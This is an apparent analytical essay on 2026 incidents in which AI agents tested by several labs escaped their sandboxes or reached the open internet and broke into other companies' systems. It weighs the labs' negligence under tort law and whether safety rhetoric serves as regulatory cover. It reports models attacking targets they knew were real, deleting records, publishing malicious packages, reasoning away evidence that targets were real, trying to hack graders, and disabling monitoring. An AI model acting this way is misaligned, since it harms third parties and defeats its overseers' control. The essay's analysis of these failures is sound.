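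The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, so the model didn't have to break out to reach it. Anthropic admits that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

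The three models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In four runs it attacked that company, recognized at some point that the target was real, and continued. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned.

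Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers it encountered gave the year as 2026.

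The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

In July, Anthropic judged all this to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). In other words, the company had set up the tests badly, and the models had acted on false information. That judgment would help Mensch's case, because it attributes the failure to how a company handled its system.

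By early September, Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the behavior to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. The company had rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts, with small changes to the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognize a real system, which suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

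One piece of good news from July was that the research model had stopped its attack by itself. In most of the reruns it continued, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic had missed in its first search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it could not, and broke into third parties' systems. After finding this case in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as these four. Each involved a single model working alone, and Anthropic saw no attempt to hide evidence. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate, with wider access than METR had at OpenAI.

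Anthropic's revised verdict does not clear the company of poor handling. The models behaved badly, but Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. TechSpot quotes the company as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security".

Another incident with Mythos 5 is harder to blame on Anthropic, because it happened during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet.

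### Meta, Google and the Australian website

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw to get into another company's systems during a test. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, a contractor Anthropic had also used. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that configuration errors had left internet access open at Meta and Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's agents had found an unknown flaw to get out, a difference that matters for blame.

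Meta said much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. It did not name the company whose systems its model had entered, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta promised a full retrospective after its investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

In August, US Senator Blunt Rochester released a letter about the incident (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. Her complaint is close to Mensch's, but she wanted the government to act.

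Google's case became public in September. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a record of such incidents on his blog, relays that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this on a Friday, which must have been 25 September at the latest, a few days before Mensch's interview.

The Australian break-in, at the Medicare statistics website, happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of it two months after learning of that attack. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August does not mention the break-in, but it discusses outside organizations only where they played a part in the Hugging Face attack. Of these cases, the break-in raises the most serious question about disclosure, because the Australian prime minister complained about the delay.

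### The incidents compared

| Incident | Date | Cause | Harm | Who discovered it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Agents under test escaped through an unknown software flaw, after earlier warnings | Access to production systems; theft of credentials, private code and data; access to accounts on other services | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July, without knowing the source; OpenAI, 21 July |
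| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Internet access left open by mistake | Break-ins at third parties | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, early September |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and July 2026 | Internet access left open by mistake | Bulk download of a company's user data; deletion of records | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July 2026 | Internet access left open by mistake | Malicious package on 15 systems; access to a security company's infrastructure | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
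| Anthropic, internal research model | Between April and July 2026 | Internet access left open by mistake | Break-in at one company's application | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Before 5 August 2026 | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Break-in at one unnamed company | — | Meta, 5 August |
| Google, Gemini | May 2026 | Test run by Irregular | Break-ins at three companies | — | Google, September |
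| OpenAI agent at an Australian government website | June 2026 | — | Unauthorized access to a Medicare statistics website | Apparently OpenAI, which informed the government | Australian government; in the news on 24 September |

The contractor Irregular was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so its mistakes, rather than independent carelessness at several companies, may have caused most of the incidents in the table. But each company chose to run a model with reduced safeguards in someone else's sandbox, and each could have checked that the sandbox was closed. Anthropic accepted this in July, writing that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

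The delays differ in how much each company knew, as well as in length. Anthropic disclosed its first break-in eight months after it happened, but for most of that time the company didn't know anything had happened. It published within a week of finding the first three cases. OpenAI had evidence of misbehaving agents in May and June but didn't recognize it as such. The more a company knew, the harder its delay is to excuse, and by that measure OpenAI's conduct before 7 July looks worse than Anthropic's failure to watch its tests, although Anthropic's failure lasted longer.

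Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems and disclosed it publicly, which helped OpenAI recognize that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's statement then led Anthropic to review its records. Without that first disclosure, several of these break-ins might still be unknown, so the number of disclosed incidents depends partly on how hard each company has looked. Other kinds of cases have surfaced too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 cases of misbehavior by large AI companies' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that users did not want.

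## Whether the failures amount to negligence

Mensch used "negligence" in its everyday sense, to mean carelessness. In the remarks that International Business Times quoted, he cited no court ruling or regulator's finding. But negligence is also a legal term with a fairly definite test, which is useful even outside a lawsuit because it helps to tell bad practice from bad luck.

### The elements of negligence

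A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue, and most tort liability in the United States arises from negligence, as Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* notes. To win, a plaintiff must prove four elements:

1. Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff a certain level of care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances.
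3. Causation: the breach led to the harm, and the harm was of a kind the defendant could have foreseen.
4. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A negligence claim fails if any element is missing, so a company can be careless, in the sense Mensch probably meant, without being liable.

French law is similar. Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair it, and article 1241 extends this to damage caused by "négligence" or "imprudence". French courts look for a fault, damage and a causal link between them. They do not treat duty as a separate element, but they too compare the defendant with a reasonable person.

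### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbor and sank with a cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard, and he put his reasoning into algebra. B is the burden, or cost, of a precaution. P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the loss if the harm occurs. Care is lacking when

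B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and had to bear part of the loss.

Suppose a company wants to test how well a model can hack. It could isolate the test machines completely, sharing no services with the rest of its network and copying all the necessary software over in advance. In this invented example, the hardware and the delay would cost $3 million (B), and agents that got out and damaged other companies' systems would cause a loss of $60 million (L). For simplicity, assume isolation would remove the risk entirely.

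| Chance of a harmful escape (P) | Expected loss (P × L) | Is it negligent to skip isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $600,000 | No |
| 5% | $3 million | Break-even |
| 20% | $12 million | Yes |

Only P differs between the rows. Courts estimate it from what the company knew or should have known when it made the decision, so a new warning sign can make a previously acceptable test negligent. The break-even probability is B divided by L, so a cheaper precaution is required at a lower risk. If pausing a suspicious test for a few days costs $300,000, the company should pause whenever the risk exceeds 0.5 percent.

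Nobody has reliable figures for the real cases, and L is especially hard to estimate. The formula includes losses that might have happened, which for AI agents could be far larger than those that did. If L is $200 billion, in line with Amodei's forecast for a more capable swarm, even a 1 in 10,000 chance gives an expected loss of $20 million. Anthropic warned investors in November that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A company that publishes such warnings will find it hard to argue in court that it had no reason to expect large losses.

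### Common practice as a defense

Companies accused of negligence often reply that everyone in their industry does the same. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available device. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't a full defense.

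OpenAI made a similar argument in November, when California sued it. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri has a point about fairness, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had break-ins of their own. Irreplaceable Education Fund lists other cases that had surfaced by then, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and two cases involving Anthropic's models: a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia vote counts behind a paywall. But repeated failures across an industry may only show that the whole industry was careless.

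The comparison with the tugs is fairly close, because the July 2026 tests lacked a precaution that OpenAI knew how to build. Radios existed in 1928, and chain-of-thought monitoring existed well before the tests. OpenAI was already using it on internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

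### Duty and breach at OpenAI

Leech and Fraser (2026) point out in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* that neither of the investigations published on 26 August assessed whether OpenAI was negligent. METR studied the agents' behavior, and OpenAI concentrated on technical lessons. Anyone applying the legal test for negligence has to work from facts collected for other purposes.

Duty is probably the easiest element to prove. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A company that runs hacking agents on machines connected, however indirectly, to the internet can foresee harm to strangers. Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has also barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Clyde & Co, writing about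 the incident in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), likewise expects responsibility to stay with the organizations that develop, deploy or control such systems.

The evidence of breach is much stronger for late June than for the spring. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote an unexpected file to the package server on 20 April, and another tried and failed to reach the internet through the server on 8 May. A reasonable company might have overlooked both. By 27 June, however, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were moving through the research network, and the staff on call let the test continue. That decision is hard to defend under the Hand formula, because pausing the test would have been a small burden compared with the harm that agents trained to hack might do next.

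Leech and Fraser write that OpenAI detected problems three times and either dismissed them or failed to escalate them. They probably mean the sightings in May, the alert of 27 June and the outage investigation of 5 July. The description is fair for the first two. In July, responders repaired what they found, and the criticism is that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests only two days later.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. The state still has to prove this, but the allegation could matter a good deal. A company's own rules are good evidence of which precautions it considered reasonable and affordable, though they don't set the legal standard.

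OpenAI's best defense is that both the agents' teamwork and the software flaws they used were new. But only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not how it comes about. Here, that harm was a hacking agent breaking out of its test and into someone else's computer, which the sandbox was meant to prevent. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That may be too strong for early May, when nobody had seen agents cooperate in this way, but it is much more persuasive for 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests.

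### Causation and damage

Stopping the June test might have made a difference to the July attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI could argue otherwise because the attacking agents belonged to later runs and used a different flaw. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. It also found that unauthorized communication between agents grew more serious over one of the training runs that contributed to this model. During the earlier lapse, the model may therefore have learned habits that it used in July.

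The claim that current monitoring would have raised the alarm a day early also supports causation, though an alarm only helps if someone acts on it. In June, someone received an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

Damage is the weakest element. Hugging Face had repairs to pay for and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but neither company has published a total cost. American courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost when a gas leak drove residents away. OpenAI could argue that much of Hugging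 Face's loss was also purely financial. French law has no such general rule, so the same facts might make a better case in France than in California.

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he instead asked OpenAI to release the records of what its agents had done and to contribute $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defenses. The $100 million is not an estimate of the damage. Other victims may come forward. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, and that California says some of the agents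 reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

Conduct can be careless even when it does little damage, as when a driver runs a red light and only dents a bumper. Mensch's charge was about his rivals' conduct, so breach of duty matters most to it, and there is good evidence of breach.

OpenAI's repairs in July count in its favor for the period after the attack, but they cannot make its earlier decisions reasonable. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. These steps limit the harm and may persuade a court not to punish the company. California's rules of evidence also prevent a plaintiff from using later repairs as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. OpenAI's monitoring problems continued after the repairs. In early October, Boone reports, the company disclosed that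 agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The legal case against Anthropic may be simpler than the one against OpenAI, even though Anthropic had fewer warnings. Checking that its test machines were offline would have been such a small burden (B) that almost any risk is enough to require it. Causation is also straightforward by Anthropic's own account, and deleting a company's records is clearly damage.

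Anthropic would argue that it relied on its contractor, Irregular. American law does not usually hold a company liable for an independent contractor's negligence, except in some cases of unusually dangerous work. But Anthropic was itself responsible for not having any of its own staff watch the tests as they ran.

Meta and Google have disclosed too little for anyone to assess each element of negligence, but that would not necessarily protect them. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light. She argues that a court can reasonably infer fault from the event itself, without access to the car's data. The same inference seems to suit a hacking test that ends inside another company's systems. Lior thinks that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear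 the main responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. On that view, Irregular might have to share the blame for the tests it set up.

### Liability without negligence

Some lawyers think negligence is the wrong standard for advanced AI. Tech Policy Press published an argument for treating it as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with explosives. Someone who does such an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, had argued for this kind of strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He also proposed punitive damages when a small harm could easily have been a catastrophe, because no court could make a company pay for the catastrophe afterwards. The Hugging Face break-in is such a case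 if Amodei's forecast is anywhere near right.

The choice between the two standards depends on whether companies can make agents safe by taking care, which Mensch and his opponents also dispute. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for activities that stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. If good containment and monitoring make agents safe, as Mensch implies, then an escape is a sign of negligence and the ordinary standard works. If they don't, a careful company could still cause a disaster, and the problem would be the danger of the agents themselves rather than negligence.

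Criminal law offers little help in judging whether the failures were negligent. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies the same problem with Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990. The firm sees a possible gap in the law, because negligently releasing a system that can do real damage may not be an offense.

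### Lawsuits and official inquiries

By mid-August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had opened an investigation into whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated consumer protection law, and that he had subpoenaed the company.

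On 29 September, the day of Mensch's interview, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*), and it wants the court to prevent further hacking. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

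California's own case is the most important so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community. He does not allege negligence. Bonta could win on the first claim by proving that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive, without showing that its precautions were inadequate. The nuisance claim is closer to Mensch's charge, because a court must weigh the harm against the usefulness of the activity to decide whether the interference is unreasonable.

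OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. Losing control in a test does not always harm an outsider, and the total depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control. Still, with more than 80 cases, it is hard to call the Hugging Face attack a freak event. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. Pusateri told Boone that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

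Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The orders he wants would probably matter more, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged violations.

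Also in November, four advocacy groups led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and they seek court orders, not money. Unlike Mensch, they allege that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists. If that is true, better containment by the same companies would not be enough.

By early December 2026, no court or regulator had ruled that any of these incidents amounted to negligence. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of negligence and gross negligence in a lawsuit (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*), but that suit concerns harm to people who used ChatGPT, including a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Rinkerman (2026) examines civil and criminal liability for this kind of chatbot harm. A ruling in the Florida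 case may clarify how much care an AI developer owes the public, but the court will not have to decide whether OpenAI should have stopped its test on 27 June.

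## Whether the safety debate works as a cover

Negligence by some of Mistral's rivals wouldn't prove that the safety debate covers for them. Whether it does depends on what "cover" means. The debate could hide the failures. It could shift the blame from one company to the whole industry, or to the technology itself. Or it could help the leading companies win rules that protect them from competitors such as Mistral. Mensch's remark to CNBC was about hiding or excusing negligence, while Mistral's statement two weeks earlier was also about rules.

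### Hiding the failures

The most literal reading of "cover" is that the debate hides the alleged negligence, and the evidence for that is weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted break-ins by early August. The two reports on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, more than two weeks before Amodei's essay. By the time the argument about slowing down dominated the news, anyone could read how OpenAI's agents had organized themselves and what the company's staff had missed in June.

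Amodei also drew attention to the attack, citing it as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He links to METR's investigation and to Anthropic's report on its own break-ins, and warns readers not to dismiss the attack because it did little damage or involved only one company. He risked little by publicizing it, since the failure was a competitor's, and he gives Anthropic's incidents only half a sentence. Still, he would be unlikely to build his case on the worst accident at an AI laboratory if he wanted the public to forget about such accidents.

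Some failures did stay hidden while the debate went on. The Australian break-in and Google's three came out only in September, months after they happened, and OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it later reported to California's attorney general. These gaps support a complaint about secrecy, but the failures stayed hidden because the companies kept quiet about them, not because of the safety debate.

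The debate may even have made it harder for AI companies to keep quiet about failures. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI had said its agents had escaped from a sandbox again the previous weekend and that it was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI disclosed this escape within about a week, at the height of the debate. That doesn't prove public pressure caused the disclosure, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the debate were helping companies hide failures.

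A milder version of the charge is more plausible. Public attention is limited, and talk of extinction can crowd out dull questions, such as who checked whether a test machine was online. Coxon's posts surely reached far more people than will read OpenAI's technical report. Testing whether such distraction happened would require comparing how closely the press followed the incidents before and after 12 September.

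### Shifting the blame

Amodei writes that it would be a mistake to see the Hugging Face attack as the failure of one company. This is sensible as advice to other laboratories, because a company that considers an accident somebody else's fault has little reason to check its own systems. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

Amodei's argument is less satisfactory as an account of who was responsible. His summary of the attack describes only what the agents did: they attacked targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack their grader. It omits the OpenAI employees who let a suspicious test continue on 27 June. Amodei could reply that competition makes such decisions more likely, because a company in a race doesn't want to stop its tests. That may be true, but OpenAI could have paused one test for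 a few days at any pace of development.

Blaming the whole industry for carelessness is also different from blaming the technology, because several companies are still at fault. If agents escape no matter how carefully people handle them, perhaps the companies are at fault only for having built them. Amodei doesn't go that far, since he wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. OpenAI's reply to California's lawsuit in November, that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge, was closer to an excuse.

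The incidents give some support to both views. Break-ins by four companies' models within a year suggest a common problem. But three of the companies used the same contractor, and the causes at Anthropic and Meta were configuration errors that a simple check could have revealed. When Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents, it also moved some of the blame from its staff to its models. The reruns gave it good grounds for this, but they did not excuse the open connection. Mensch therefore has a point about blame, although it applies better to OpenAI's November defense than to Amodei's essay.

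Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, had more reason than most people to want a single culprit, but he supported a measure for the whole industry. He endorsed Amodei's proposal to embed independent evaluators in AI companies, even though he wrote on X that "it's not time to slow down but to accelerate", according to *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). His company profits when developers release more models, which may explain why he prefers acceleration. His support for evaluators is harder to explain by self-interest. It also makes it difficult to see Amodei's whole plan as a cover, because evaluators with the right to publish could expose negligence at the company where they work.

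### How safety rules can protect incumbents

The most common accusation against the American companies is regulatory capture, in which rules are made or bent to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries seek regulation because it is useful to them, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. A few companies share the gains, so each has a good reason to lobby. The costs are spread over millions of customers, who hardly notice them. Control over the entry of new competitors is among the most valuable things a government can offer an established industry.

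One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, for which trucks were less of a threat. But a rule that helps an incumbent can also prevent real damage. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if the limits were also there to protect the roads.

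In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a dominant company might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its competitors more, they may raise their prices or produce less, which pushes up the market price. The dominant company gains if that price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. It can gain this way without driving anyone out of business or taking losses in a price war.

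Suppose a new law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on tests and audits. A large company sells 1 billion units of its service a year and a small one sells 20 million. For simplicity, assume that neither loses any sales.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost per unit sold | 1 cent | 50 cents |
| Change in profit if the price stays the same | −$10 million | −$10 million |
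| Change in profit if the price rises by 5 cents | +$40 million | −$9 million |

The price might rise because the cost keeps new companies from entering the market. The large company gains if the increase is more than 1 cent. If the increase is smaller, the company loses money and has no selfish reason to support the law unless it expects another advantage.

Exemptions can reverse this effect. If the law in the example applied only to the large company, the small one would pay nothing. California's SB 53 works somewhat like this. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Lawfare, a site for legal and policy analysis, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. He also wants governments to require embedded evaluators only at other frontier companies.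 These positions make it harder to argue that he wants to crush small startups.

A speed limit affects competition differently from a compliance cost. The leaders keep their lead if every developer has to slow down equally, but a company some way behind can keep going and catch up if the limit applies only to the most capable models. Amodei's essay allows either design, but he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He probably meant this to reassure his American readers, but preserving that lead is the problem for a French company trying to overtake US developers.

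### The criticism from Europe

In its September statement, Mistral accused "some incumbents" of pushing for regulation that would favor them and noted that the risks had been clear for months, as Loeve and colleagues report. If the companies had long known of the danger, their sudden interest in rules looks opportunistic. This argument is weak against Amodei, who had asked for regulation well before September.

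Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, told Reuters that the American companies wanted to make "everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". His description fits a slowdown that applies equally to everyone, but not one limited to the frontier. Lescure isn't neutral, since the French state has an indirect stake in Mistral.

Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, called the American proposals "totally self-serving" and said the companies wanted to keep customers dependent on their services. Europe does rely heavily on American models, and a slowdown that held European developers back could prolong that reliance. But this wouldn't prove that the companies intended it, and Auphan's quoted remarks include no evidence that they did.

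Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German AI startup Black Forest Labs, warned that using "arbitrary thresholds" to keep newcomers behind the big laboratories would discourage open innovation close to the frontier. This is a serious answer to the argument from exemptions, because an exemption helps a small developer only while it stays small or behind. The developer loses the exemption just as it becomes able to challenge the leaders, and must then pay for compliance that the leaders have already organized. Mistral plans to train bigger models and could soon be in that position.

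How much this matters depends on what the rules require. Mistral had just raised €3 billion, so spending $10 million a year on tests and audits would hardly stop it. Having to wait many months for permission to release a model would be a much bigger problem, because the delay would set back a company that is trying to catch up.

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, used the term "regulatory capture" itself. He objected to the combination of three features in Amodei's plan: a handful of large companies would define what is dangerous, choose the inspectors and receive an exemption from competition law. This resembles an industry without a regulator more than Stigler's captured regulator. Amodei defended the plan on the grounds that legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. His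 call in November for a federal law partly answers Kersting, since legislators would then set the limits, but the objection stands until such a law exists.

Other Europeans cared less about American motives than about catching up. Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant for European companies, saying they first had to close the technological gap. Germany's digital ministry thought stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty. Both are reasons for Europe not to slow down, whatever Amodei's motives are.

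### The criticism in the United States

The scholar and critic Dave Karpf offers the most careful version of the charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that hindered it. Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, Anthropic has already paid much of the cost that such a law would impose on its rivals.

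Yet Karpf believes Amodei is sincere. He objects that Amodei puts commercial ambition first, and as evidence he says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI postponed its share sale and cited safety, so it did better than Anthropic by this test, although Karpf trusts Sam Altman less. This suggests that a single business decision is a poor measure of sincerity, because companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

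Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn similar salaries from the same funders would depend on the industry, while those who earn a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose auditors failed to stop the fraud at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If Karpf and Gyges are right, evaluators could themselves become a cover, reassuring the public while finding little.

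Karpf proposes that the government enforce the laws it already has instead. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Mensch would presumably want something close to this if negligence is his main concern.

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, attacked Amodei's ideas about regulation in August, before the pacing essay. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. His argument is mainly about the harm regulation would do. Long queues would also hurt Anthropic, so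 this argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei wants regulation for commercial gain. Amodei had just written that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that critics should press this point instead of complaining about "messaging and marketing".

In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while also seeking an antitrust waiver so they could agree on limits to development, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. The two requests are consistent if the agreement is meant to last only until a law passes, but a company that only wanted binding rules would not need the waiver after that. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that month that there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption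 for the most powerful companies in history.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to build a barrier against competitors. The article describes a request to Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay had asked for a "narrow" waiver for certain safety conversations. If the companies did ask for much more in private than he had proposed in public, the suspicion of capture is considerably stronger.

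Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, who are outside government, were equally dismissive. In the subtitle of their 2026 article in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also promise a way to structure safety talks. One can distrust the exemption and still want the companies to discuss safety with one another.

The critics disagree about how regulation would affect the companies. President Trump asked why industry leaders would want rules that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Under the theory of regulatory capture, those rules would make the leaders richer. Both could be true of different rules, but a critic who wants to show capture has to explain how a specific rule would help a specific company.

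### The antitrust suit

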